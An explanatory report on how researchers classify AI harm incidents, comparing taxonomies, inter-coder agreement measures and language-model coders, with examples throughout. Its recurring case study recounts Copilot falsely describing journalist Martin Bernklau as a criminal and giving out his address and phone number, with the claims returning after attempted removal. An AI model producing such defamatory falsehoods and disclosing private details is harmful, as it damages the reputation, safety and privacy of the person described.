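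The paper reports 41 harms in 12 categories, although its chart shows 48. The largest category is loss of autonomy, with 178 entries, mostly impersonation and violations of intellectual property or personality rights. Political and economic harms come next with 106 entries, while privacy and security has 47.

The low privacy count is misleading. Li and colleagues put impersonation under autonomy, sexualisation under psychological harm and defamation under reputational harm. Lee and colleagues would class many of the same events as privacy risks, as either exposure or distortion. Coders also recorded only the two harms they considered most severe in each incident, which may lower the count further by leaving out privacy violations they ranked third.

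There are 14 failure modes in four categories:

| Category | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, meaning false output presented as fact (56) |
| Release | 9 | Failure to anticipate a plausible use (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

Malicious use alone appears in about 40% of incidents. Undisclosed or unwelcome use, where people expected human work and got AI output, appears in another 80 incidents. An incident can involve more than one failure. When a lawyer cites chatbot-invented cases in court, the coders record both hallucination and improper use, because the lawyer should have checked the cases.

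Most of the harm fell on parties who had not chosen to interact with the system, such as the subject of a deepfake, a magazine flooded with machine-written stories, or society as a whole. In all but one case, harms to autonomy fell on individuals or organisations other than the user. Only reputational harms tended to fall on the people or organisations using or supplying the AI.

Li and colleagues see a breakdown of accountability in this pattern. Normally, someone who adopts a risky technology bears at least some of the risk. With generative AI, users and developers get most of the benefits, while many of the people harmed never agreed to take part and have only slow remedies, such as suing the developer. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to protect these people, and Li and colleagues think outside oversight will probably be necessary.

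The finding is plausible, but it depends on which harms get reported. Li and colleagues accept that the slow harms missing from incident databases, such as addiction and isolation, may mostly affect users, which would change the balance.

An earlier analysis of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that most incidents harmed the person interacting with the system and that most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, since the earlier study covered AI of all kinds. A study of speech generators supports this explanation, because it also found that most harm fell on people other than the user. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand, so generative AI may not explain the whole difference.

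In the abstract of their May 2025 preprint, Li and colleagues described most incidents as "caused by" use-related issues, but they changed this to "associated with" in the published version. They explain that public reports generally can't establish causation. The same caution should apply to the causes Hadan and colleagues identify, which also come from public reports.

### What a developer would learn

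Hadan and colleagues trace 58% of incidents to organisations, while Li and colleagues link 60% to the way people use AI. The results differ partly because Hadan and colleagues include facial recognition and other systems that don't generate content, and partly because the two studies define causes differently. If a publisher puts AI-generated art on a book cover without telling readers, Li and colleagues would call that undisclosed use. Hadan and colleagues would probably call it a lack of transparency, which they count as an organisational cause. Companies can therefore be responsible for incidents that Li and colleagues class as use-related.

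The table shows how the two schemes differ in practice by applying both to an incident that Hadan and colleagues discuss. A chatbot falsely accused a German journalist of serious crimes, apparently because he had spent years reporting on court cases about abuse and fraud. The codes for type, cause and disclosure in the first column come from their paper, and the rest follow from the definitions.

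| Question | Hadan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | False, unexpected or disappointing AI behaviour | Defamation |
| Why? | AI error, and a gap in the law | Hallucination |
| Who was responsible? | The algorithm, the developer or both | Not recorded |
| Who was harmed? | A "single user" | The end user, or an individual beyond the end user |
| Who revealed it? | The victim | Not recorded |

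Li and colleagues' scheme describes the victim better. Hadan and colleagues use "single user harm" for almost any injury to an individual, including injury to people in deepfakes who may never have used the software. A developer can't tell from that label whether an on-screen warning would have reached the person at risk. Li and colleagues' scheme classes the journalist as an end user if he was asking the chatbot about himself, and as an individual beyond the end user if a stranger was asking. In the second case, no warning to users would have told him about the accusation.

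Hadan and colleagues give more detail about what came next. They report that the developer tried to correct the false accusations, but the accusations came back after a while. They found the same pattern in five incidents altogether. A developer could learn from this to check later whether a deleted false answer has returned. Li and colleagues' scheme has no place to record a failed repair.

A company planning a voice-cloning product would also examine different risks under the two schemes. In Li and colleagues' data, malicious use is the most common failure for every kind of output except text, where hallucination is also prevalent. They conclude that tests of what a model can do mostly address harms to users, so the company would also have to examine how customers might use cloned voices against other people. Under Hadan and colleagues' scheme, the company would examine its own conduct: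 whether the speakers in the training data consented, whether the terms of service are clear, and whether any feature rewards people for imitating someone without permission.

CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* more simply divides six mechanisms into intentional and unintentional harm. That division would help the company separate fraud by customers from mistakes by its software, but a developer would still need to know which of its own decisions had made the fraud easier.

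Hadan and colleagues say they couldn't untangle the internal decisions and management practices behind the incidents, and Li and colleagues couldn't examine the components of the systems involved. Public reports rarely contain this information. A developer investigating its own incident has access to it, and could use both sets of categories to decide what to ask its staff and what to look for in its logs.

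## Why coders classify the same incident differently

Researchers outside a company usually have only press reports to work from, and two careful people can read the same report and choose different categories. For example, what happened to the German court reporter is fairly simple, but there are several reasonable ways to code it.

### One chatbot answer under four schemes

In August 2024 Martin Bernklau, who had reported on trials in Tübingen for decades, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. He wanted to see how it presented the articles on his culture blog, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. Copilot falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. The descriptions were of defendants in cases he had covered, according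 to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. The chatbot also gave his full address and telephone number, and offered directions to his home.

Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors declined to act because no real person had made the accusations. When Bavaria's data protection office contacted Microsoft, the false claims disappeared for a few days and then came back.

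Of Lee and colleagues' 12 privacy risks, the accusations fit distortion, which means spreading false or misleading information about someone. The address and telephone number fit disclosure. A coder can record both, because the scheme allows several risks per case. But a coder could also leave the case out, since Lee and colleagues removed some cases from their sample for concerning inaccuracy rather than privacy.

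Hadan and colleagues don't name the people or products in their incidents, but one of their descriptions matches this case. They coded it as false, unexpected or disappointing AI behaviour, which makes it a system failure. None of their 13 incident types clearly covers a chatbot that gives out someone's address.

CSET's version for the AIID has three kinds of intangible harm. A coder could classify the Bernklau incident as harmful content because of the accusations, or as a violation of rights because the accusations affected Bernklau's reputation and privacy.

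Software assigned the MIT codes in the AI Incident Database's entry for *Incident 770*. It classified the case as misinformation, and as an unintentional harm that an AI system caused after deployment. A human coder could defend "compromise of privacy" instead, or "lack of capability", which belongs to the domain for system failures.

| Scheme | Likely code | Another defensible choice |
|---|---|---|
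| Lee and colleagues | Distortion and disclosure | Out of scope, as inaccuracy |
| Hadan and colleagues | False, unexpected or disappointing AI behaviour | No clear alternative |
| CSET's version for the AIID | Harmful content | Violation of rights |
| MIT domains | False or misleading information | Compromise of privacy, or lack of capability |

This incident can be classified as a privacy harm, misinformation or a system failure, depending on the scheme and sometimes on the coder. Someone searching the AIID by MIT's privacy code would miss it.

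### Overlapping categories and several harms

The three descriptions are compatible. "Privacy" describes the interest Copilot's answer damaged, "misinformation" describes the content of the answer, and "system failure" describes how the answer came about. Coders only have to choose between them when a scheme puts all three in the same list and allows one answer, as MIT's domains do on the AIID's page. Two coders who understand the case the same way can then disagree about which aspect matters most.

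The case also contains two harms that need different treatment, which a single code for the incident would not show. The chatbot made false accusations against Bernklau and gave out his real contact details. A filter that blocked only the accusations would leave his address available. Blocking everything about him would address both harms, but would also stop people from finding his journalism through the chatbot. According to heise, OpenAI has said that its own system can block all information about a person but can't block only the false parts.

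Some studies limit the number of codes per incident so that incidents are easier to compare. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children and gave each at most one code for harm to individuals, one for harm to the wider population and one for the main failure. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. They coded the individual harm as a loss of rights and freedoms, because he was not physically injured, and the main failure as the detector's unreliability. They also note that no person had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded, which another coder could reasonably call the main failure.

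Li and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, kept only the two most severe harms in each incident, judging severity by the size of the affected group and how bad the harm could be. In Bernklau's case, two coders might both identify damage to his reputation, emotional distress and the disclosure of his address. If one keeps reputation and distress while the other keeps reputation and disclosure, their records share only one harm, and only the second coder's record classifies the case as a privacy incident.

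A limit of this kind is useful for finding the worst harms but not for counting privacy violations. Lee and colleagues' scheme avoids the problem by asking a separate yes-or-no question for each harm, though these questions take longer to answer.

### Missing facts and the worst-case rule

Press reports often leave out facts that coders need to apply a codebook. Bernklau found the accusations by asking about himself. The accounts in heise and The Decoder don't mention a stranger who believed the accusations or an editor who stopped hiring him, so it is unclear whether his reputation suffered or was only at risk. This matters because CSET's general framework separates harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred.

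Li and colleagues dealt with such gaps by assuming the worst case, as they did with the chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down. This keeps an incident in the data when a reporter didn't follow up on what happened to the victim. But two coders given this same instruction may imagine different worst cases. For Bernklau, one might picture the loss of his livelihood, a financial harm, while the other might picture a physical harm, in which someone believed the accusations and used Copilot's directions to find his home.

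The rule can also make harms look more certain than they are. Li and colleagues record actual and worst-case harms in the same field, so a count of that field combines the two. Jiao and colleagues separately flag cases where they assumed a plausible worst case. This is better because readers can remove the flagged cases and check whether a finding still holds.

Coders can also leave the field empty. Jiao and colleagues did this for 112 incidents (8.4%) whose reports didn't support any category of harm to an individual, but kept those incidents in their other counts. Empty fields make the data less complete, but they show how much the reporters left out.

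### Causes inferred from press reports

The cause of an incident is usually harder to establish than the harm. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) attributes the accusations against the reporter, Bernklau, to how language models learn which words tend to appear together. In this account, the model came to associate him with abuse and fraud because his name appeared on many articles about those crimes. This is plausible, but the article says his work must "presumably" have been in the training data, because the public doesn't know exactly what Microsoft and OpenAI used.

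When The Decoder asked Copilot about Bernklau after his story had become public, the chatbot cited mostly unrelated web sources, including videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem. If Copilot also used web sources for its original answer, the fault may lie partly in how it searched or combined what it found. Microsoft might need to change the model if the training data caused the error, but only the search component if the search caused it. "Hallucination" covers both causes, so a developer can't tell from that code which one to investigate.

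Reporters also disagree about what corrected Copilot's answers. By September 2024, Copilot was telling people that an AI system had falsely accused Bernklau. Nieman Lab attributes this to an automatic response that Microsoft had engineered. The Decoder, which got a similar answer, attributes it to a news report that Copilot had found online. Each could be right about the answer it describes, but a coder who records what the developer did to fix the problem has to decide which account to believe.

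Even the legal cause is open to dispute. Hadan and colleagues coded a gap in the law, which fits the prosecutors' refusal to act. But EU data protection law already gives people a right to have false information about them corrected, and Hadan and colleagues coded legal non-compliance in other cases where developers wouldn't correct a system's false output. A coder could argue for that code here too, since Microsoft tried to remove the claims but failed to keep them out.

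The GMF scheme (Goals, Methods, and Failures) makes this uncertainty part of the coding. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, ask annotators to mark each label as "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if they think it more likely than usual but can't be sure. ("Open source" in the title refers to publicly reported incidents, not to software.) The annotators work in stages:

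1. They identify the system's goal, which the reports nearly always reveal.
2. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal, to see what technology those systems used.
3. They combine this with the reports and their technical knowledge to choose likely methods.
4. They look up incidents with similar methods, and use them to choose likely technical failures.
5. They link each label to passages in the reports and explain their reasoning in a comment.

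Pittaras and McGregor use a Facebook translation error as an example. Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's Arabic post saying "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The system was obviously meant to translate posts. News reports mentioned that Facebook used neural networks and that Arabic's many dialects made translation difficult. The annotators compared the case with earlier translation errors, including sexist output from Google Translate, and inferred that limited and skewed training data had contributed to the error.

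In the first 41 incidents, about 49% of the labels were "known" and 51% "potential". Because these figures include goals, they understate the uncertainty about methods and failures. Incidents averaged 1.2 goal labels, 2.4 method labels and 3.8 failure labels. If every goal label was known, about 61% of the method and failure labels were potential.

The AIID's page for Bernklau's case has no GMF labels, but an annotator could mark question answering as a known goal and a language model as a known method, and should probably mark any specific failure as potential. Readers can then see which parts of the record are guesses. They can also tell from the comments whether two annotators disagree about the evidence or about the meaning of a label.

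Annotators who use earlier incidents as precedents may repeat labelling mistakes. For example, if annotators wrongly blame training data for several early chatbot errors, later annotators who look up those cases may do the same. Agreement would then rise as the mistake spread. Annotators could reduce this risk by recording a first opinion before they look at similar cases.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

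The simplest measure of agreement is the share of incidents that two coders label the same way. It can be misleading, because coders who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two coders, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether each one involves privacy:

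| | Coder B: privacy | Coder B: not privacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: privacy** | 20 | 10 |
| **Coder A: not privacy** | 10 | 60 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 incidents, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder answers "privacy" 30% of the time. If they assigned labels at random at these rates, both would say "privacy" on 9% of incidents (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say "not privacy" on 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

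The 80% agreement rate makes the coders look more consistent on privacy than they were, because most of the agreement comes from incidents that neither thought involved privacy. Of the 40 incidents that at least one of them labelled as privacy, they agreed on only half. Yet each coder would report 30 privacy incidents, so a reader who compared only their totals would see no disagreement.

Kappa also depends on how common a category is. If both coders had said "privacy" on 5 incidents and "not privacy" on 75, with the same 20 disagreements, they would still agree 80% of the time, but kappa would fall to about 0.22. It is therefore risky to compare kappas for rare and common harms without checking the underlying counts.

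### What studies report

Jiao and colleagues also use Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that corrects for chance agreement and can handle missing answers. By convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones.

| Study | Incidents tested | What the coders decided | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 65 of 321 | Which of 12 privacy risks were present | Average kappa 0.94, and above 0.8 for every risk |
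| Jiao and colleagues | 150 of 1,331 | Category of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 of 1,331 | Main failure | Alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 of 1,331 | Whether to flag a worst case | Kappa 0.58 |

Lee and colleagues' result is excellent, but it comes from favourable conditions. Their two coders had worked through 132 other cases together, refining the definitions until they agreed on every code, before coding the 65 test cases separately. One of them then coded the remaining 124 alone. The test shows that two people who have spent a long time with a codebook can apply it consistently, but not that a journalist or a company's privacy officer would get the same results from the written definitions.

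The test also probably included few cases of the rare risks. Insecurity appears in 17 of the 321 cases, so a sample of 65 would contain three or four. If both coders identified the same three cases and one coder identified a fourth, kappa would be about 0.85. If the other coder also identified a case that the first had missed, kappa would fall to about 0.73.

Jiao and colleagues' coders had a harder task, since they had to choose a single main failure for each incident. They disagreed most often over whether a system had violated the norms of its setting or broken rules on governance, and over whether someone had used it improperly or maliciously. The first pair of categories covers 625 of the 1,331 incidents, so different coders could produce a noticeably different ranking of failures. The researchers call their findings on failures provisional, which seems right. (What the study found about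 harms to children is a separate question.)

Coders agreed less on the worst-case flags than on the other two. This is some evidence that they find it hard to judge when a report is uncertain enough to justify a worst case, although the test doesn't measure whether they imagined the same worst case.

The two studies used different incidents, questions and coder preparation, so these results don't prove that Lee and colleagues' taxonomy is better. A fair comparison would require new coders to apply both taxonomies to the same incidents after the same amount of training.

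Some studies report only that the coders reached consensus. Hadan and colleagues and Li and colleagues each had two people code separately and then discuss their disagreements, but neither paper's description of its methods says how often the coders agreed before those discussions. Discussion can correct careless mistakes. Hadan and colleagues were also still changing their codes every week, so a single agreement figure would have been hard to interpret. But consensus does not show whether the coders first disagreed on 5% of incidents or on half of them.

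Researchers can also test categories while they are still writing them. Li and colleagues describe how Abercrombie and colleagues developed AIAAIC's harm taxonomy by analysing use cases, reviewing earlier literature and testing how annotators applied it to reported incidents. Its main categories are autonomy, physical harm, psychological harm, reputation, finance and business, human rights and civil liberties, society and culture, politics and the economy, and the environment. Privacy is a specific harm within the scheme, not a main category. Bernklau's case could fall under reputation, psychological harm or human rights, so it would be a useful test case. If annotators split between the three, the researchers can add a rule or allow several answers before anyone starts counting incidents.

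### Why agreement doesn't prove that categories are right

Coders can agree because they all make the same mistake. If a codebook told them to classify every false chatbot answer only as misinformation, they could agree perfectly on Bernklau's case without recording that Copilot had given out his address. The rule would make coding more consistent but the data less useful to anyone working on privacy.

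Coders can also agree because they rely on the same source. The AIID lists three reports for the incident, but they are not all independent, because heise and The Decoder both took the story from the German public broadcaster SWR. If SWR had misunderstood something, coders who read both articles would probably all repeat the error.

Coders can also disagree because evidence is missing, so low agreement doesn't prove that the categories are wrong. Pittaras and McGregor expect annotators to disagree most about systems whose workings are hidden, and they treat that disagreement as information about the incident. In Bernklau's case, two experts might disagree over whether the model or the web search was at fault because the public evidence doesn't settle it, and forcing them to agree would hide that uncertainty.

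Checking whether a code is right takes evidence that the coders didn't have. Microsoft's logs might show what Copilot retrieved before it answered, and engineers could test whether it repeated the accusations with web search switched off. To check the category of harm, a coder could ask Bernklau what had affected him most. Few studies of public incidents can make such checks, so a high kappa is best treated as a minimum requirement. Reasonable agreement keeps a count from depending too much on who did the coding, but the count may still measure the wrong thing.

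### What the databases' own labels miss

Database editors also classify incidents, and researchers often use their labels to decide which incidents to read. Two studies checked how many relevant cases selecting by label left out.

Lee and colleagues sampled 69 of the 685 cases without the AIAAIC repository's privacy label, and 11 (16%) involved privacy risks. If the same share holds for all 685, about 109 involve privacy risks but lack the label. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 180.

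The researchers also rejected some of the labelled cases, keeping 310 of the 364. By their standards, a privacy label was right about 85% of the time, and the labels covered about 74% of the relevant cases in the repository.

If the editors and the researchers are treated as two coders, these numbers give a rough agreement of 84% across the 1,049 cases and a kappa of about 0.67. The kappa could be as low as 0.54 or as high as 0.76 because of uncertainty about missed cases, but it is well below the 0.94 between Lee and colleagues' own two coders. Some of the gap comes from scope, because 21 of the rejected cases didn't involve AI. The researchers also knew which cases the editors had labelled, which may have raised the agreement. Still, the comparison suggests that people who haven't trained together agree much less about what counts as an AI privacy incident.

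Hadan and colleagues' labels seem to have missed an even larger share. They read 20 reports that had neither a privacy nor an ethics label, and 12 met their definitions. Of the 622 reports in their period, 210 were labelled and 412 were not. If the sample's rate holds for all 412, about 247 reports were missed. If the 11 duplicates among the 210 are reports that carry both labels, the unlabelled total is 423 and the estimate rises to about 254. Both estimates are higher than the 202 reports they analysed, but a sample of 20 is very small, and the plausible range runs from about 160 to 330.

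Lee and colleagues were looking only for privacy risks, while Hadan and colleagues also accepted violations of 11 broad ethical principles. A report about a biased hiring tool, for example, could count in the second study but not in the first. Because the criteria differed, the 60% and 16% rates don't show that the editors became less careful.

Both teams argued that reading more would probably not reveal new types, because the missed cases resembled those they already had. This argument is reasonable for common types, but the checks were too small to rule out less common ones. Even if none of the 11 missed privacy cases was of a new type, new types could still make up as much as 24% of all missed cases (the 95% upper bound). The equivalent figure for Hadan and colleagues' 12 missed cases is 22%.

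The missing cases matter more for estimating how common a harm is, because editors may leave labels off some harms more often than others. For example, an editor might see Bernklau's case mainly as misinformation and not add a privacy label, but would be much less likely to leave that label off a story about facial recognition. Reading more unlabelled cases would give a more precise estimate of how many were missed. If Lee and colleagues had read 200 instead of 69 and found privacy risks at the same rate, the margin of error on their estimate of 109 missed cases would have shrunk to about 30 either way.

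## Language models as coders

Researchers who don't want to depend on editors' labels would have to read every incident themselves, and there are too many. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) counted 869 incidents and 4,406 media reports in the AIID in January 2025. The collection has since grown to about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* CSET's hand-coded labels covered only 214 incidents in 2024, and nobody has applied any of the taxonomies on the AIID's site to the whole collection by hand.

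Velázquez and colleagues made an early attempt to automate incident coding in 2024, using a language model to sort AIID incidents into a DeepMind taxonomy. According to Rao and colleagues, Velázquez's team found that most incidents arose from how people interact with AI systems.

### How the MIT AI Incident Tracker works

The best-known automated classification is the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the original version, which he built and ran on the full AIID. He wanted a method that could cope with a growing number of reports, and that could recode old incidents whenever someone revised a taxonomy. It works in four steps:

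1. The software gathers the AIID's raw reports on an incident.
2. A language model summarises the incident, lists the harms reported, and chooses MIT categories for the cause, domain and subdomain.
3. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of the harms in each of 10 categories. It receives only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to mistakes.
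4. The software stores a short justification for each label, and a confidence rating that reflects whether the reports contained enough information.

The severity scores run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. The tracker also estimates which of the EU AI Act's four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable, would apply.

The 10 harm categories include privacy infringement, which CSET's version for the AIID lacks. Researchers can use this category as another way to find privacy cases. The tracker's domain label for Bernklau's case is misinformation, but a search by privacy severity could still find it if the model listed the disclosure of his address as a harm. If the model omitted the address in the second step, the third step can't add it.

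### How its makers checked it

Mylius's early spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from a human's on a five-point scale, which is a large error. A few scores were further off.

The team ran a more formal test for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers separately coded 10 incidents and then agreed on an answer for each label. The team compared the agreed answers with those of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

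The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level. Several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on severity, cause and domain without any changes to their instructions. But on the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict.

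The team then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies.

This is encouraging, but the test covered only 10 incidents, and the team had used those same incidents to improve the instructions. It plans to set aside some human-coded incidents for later checks.

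The human baseline is also easier to reach than it sounds, because it measures how often the reviewers agreed with each other, while the models' scores measure agreement with the consensus. Suppose two reviewers agree on seven of 10 incidents and settle the other three by choosing one reviewer's answer. The reviewers then match the consensus on an average of 8.5 incidents. A model that matches the consensus on seven reaches the baseline but does worse than the average reviewer.

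On the tracker's current page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative estimates that 5% of incidents would fall under the EU's "unacceptable" level and 26% under "high risk". These shares are less reliable than the domain counts because the models had the most difficulty assigning EU levels. The Initiative advises readers to treat all trends on the page as indicative.

### Safeguards in other studies

One common safeguard is to run the model several times. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each incident three times and kept any category that appeared at least twice. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, and its errors are independent, a two-of-three rule cuts the error rate to about 10%. But a model that misapplies a definition will probably do so in all three runs, so repetition mainly removes random variation.

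Using different models should catch more mistakes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study of security risks, combines the answers of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on 6,639 incidents. It flags incidents on which the models did not converge, so readers know which labels to treat with caution.

The most thorough recent example is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026), a study of AI incidents and companies' securities filings. The researchers grouped records from the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and AIM into 9,001 incidents, and could compare 1,901 of them with filings. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately coded a 10% sample. Across three runs, kappa between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, but only 0.66 to 0.84 for the organisation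 that deployed the system. The researchers resolved disagreements by hand. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may share some mistakes.

Their codebook also requires an exact quotation from the source for every label. A label is void if its quotation isn't in the source, and the model must answer "unknown" if no passage supports an answer. These rules make invented details easier to catch and should discourage a model from relying on what it learned about a famous case in training. Software can check that a quotation appears in the source, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the label.

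The other main safeguard is to compare the model's coding with a sample coded by people. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to record what happened after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository. The model first extracted each action and who took it, then checked the incident against a list of reparative actions, such as compensation. Three people coded a sample of 200 incidents.

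When people check a model's coding, it matters whether they see its answers first. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the researcher who coded 100 incidents did not know the model's answers, and kappa was 0.53. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers judged whether they agreed with a model's answers about which work tasks were involved, and kappa was 0.76. The two coding exercises differ, but some of the gap may be because people tend to accept a plausible answer once they have seen it.

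### The validation results

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compared a model with three or four human raters. They report the comparison in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a version of their paper on SORT questions. The table shows their results beside those of the other studies.

| Study | Model | What it coded | Model compared with people | People compared with each other |
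|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | MIT domains of risks from published frameworks | 83% accuracy | Not reported |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | Reparative actions | 87% accuracy | 93% agreement |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | Stakeholders who took the actions | 79% accuracy | 90% agreement |
| Mengesha and colleagues, 2026 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Whether incidents matched a question about self-driving cars | Average kappa 0.69 | Average kappa 0.56 |
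| Mengesha and colleagues, 2026 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Whether incidents matched a question about chatbots | Average kappa 0.81 | Average kappa 0.68 |
| Rowe and colleagues, October 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Harm categories of Reddit posts | 89.2% precision | 71.7% agreement |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Type of risk, who was harmed and other labels | Kappa 0.92 | Not reported |

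These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks and measures differ. Rao and colleagues' 83% comes from testing GPT-4o on short risk descriptions that MIT's researchers had already coded by hand, not on incidents.

The model did worse on self-driving cars than Mengesha and colleagues' overall scores suggest. Its agreement with people about whether the harm in question had occurred was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people. The researchers call the test a sanity check because it compared too few pairs of raters to have much statistical power. They also ran just one model, and only once, so the test can't show whether another run or model would give similar results. They suspect that the model's labels may have leaked to one rater, who agreed with the model perfectly.

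In the Reddit study, precision is the share of the model's labels that the researchers judged correct. They checked 129 labels on 60 posts. Privacy labels that the model missed would not have lowered the score. The researchers also disagreed with each other fairly often before agreeing on the correct labels, so the 89.2% precision depends partly on how they resolved ambiguous posts.

Rowe and colleagues did measure omissions at an earlier stage, when the model selected posts about AI harms, and they report that it found 97% of them. But they tested equal numbers of selected and rejected posts, whereas the model rejected about nine in ten posts in the full collection. One of the 50 rejected posts in the test seems to have described an AI harm. If the same 2% applies to the roughly five million rejected posts, the model missed about 100,000 posts about AI harms and found closer to 80% of the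 total. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one post, but it shows how much the test sample can affect the result.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading when a harm is rare. Suppose 60 of 1,000 incidents involve a leak of medical data, and a model answers correctly 90% of the time whether or not there was a leak. It will find 54 of the 60 leaks but also label 94 other incidents as leaks, for a total of 148, more than twice the true number. Counting a rare harm therefore requires the error rates for that harm, not an average across all categories.

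### Overlapping categories

Rao and colleagues found that most of GPT-4o's apparent errors involved three categories: malicious use, misinformation and failures of AI systems. Many of these errors were arguable. For example, one description mentioned false information, discrimination and leaks of private data. GPT-4o classified it as misinformation and MIT's human coders classified it as discrimination, so both left out privacy.

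Allmendinger and colleagues reduced this problem with rules for borderline cases. Their codebook classifies a leak of personal data caused by an attack on an AI system as a security failure. It puts intimate deepfakes under fraud and manipulation, and surveillance of workers under employment. Lee and colleagues would count many of these cases as privacy risks.

The rules probably explain part of the high agreement. Even a perfectly consistent coder following them would report fewer privacy incidents than one using Lee and colleagues' scheme. A better model can't fix this, because the codebook allows only one type of risk per incident. The MIT team is considering scoring every category instead, so that one incident could count as both misinformation and a privacy violation.

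### Thin reports

Mylius attributes some of the widest disagreements over severity to sparse or inconsistent reports. By default, Mengesha and colleagues' software gives the model even less information, only an incident's title, short description and named parties. Allmendinger and colleagues instead supplied the full text of the linked articles, which should prevent mistakes caused by a brief database summary.

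No language model can recover a fact that nobody published, so the best it can do is answer "unknown". For example, nobody has published whether Copilot's training data or its web search caused the false accusations against Bernklau.

### New models and false trends

Changing the model can create a false trend, just as a change in publicity can. If a database switches from a model that recognises 70% of privacy incidents to one that recognises 90%, its count rises by more than a quarter. The OECD has used o3-mini to assign harm types and severity in AIM, so its charts could show false trends when it changes models.

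Recoding the old incidents with the new model, as the MIT team plans to do for the whole AIID, removes the break caused by switching models. A false trend could still appear if later incidents have longer reports, because the same model may find more harms in them.

Random variation is a smaller problem with some newer models. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the cheaper Haiku 4.5. Agreement with human coders also seems to have improved. In December 2024, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* reported agreement of around 0.55 between ChatGPT and human coders, and advised using language models only to support human annotation. Allmendinger and colleagues' results suggest that this advice is now too cautious for well-defined labels.

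Good results probably don't come only from better models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was already old when Mengesha and colleagues tested it, yet it did well on narrow questions. In the MIT pilot, clearer instructions fixed a problem that several newer models shared. A research team with a vague codebook may gain more from rewriting it than from paying for a stronger model.

Even with good coding, differences between studies can be hard to interpret. Velázquez and colleagues found that most incidents arose from human interaction with AI. Among the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with filings, about 58% arose from the system's own outputs or behaviour and 25% from human interaction. Much of the difference may come from the sample, since matching removed most cases of malicious use. The newer codebook also assigns each incident to the first point at which harm occurred. Running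 both sets of instructions on the same incidents with the same model would show how much the coding matters.

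## How expected risks compare with recorded incidents

Researchers can use a language model to sort expected risks into the same categories as incidents, then check whether the harms experts worry about are the ones recorded in incident databases. Rao and colleagues did this for two groups of experts, developers and researchers.

### Model cards, frameworks and incidents

The risks that developers listed came from model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. A model card describes a model and its limitations. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards, but only 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the default template in place. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks.

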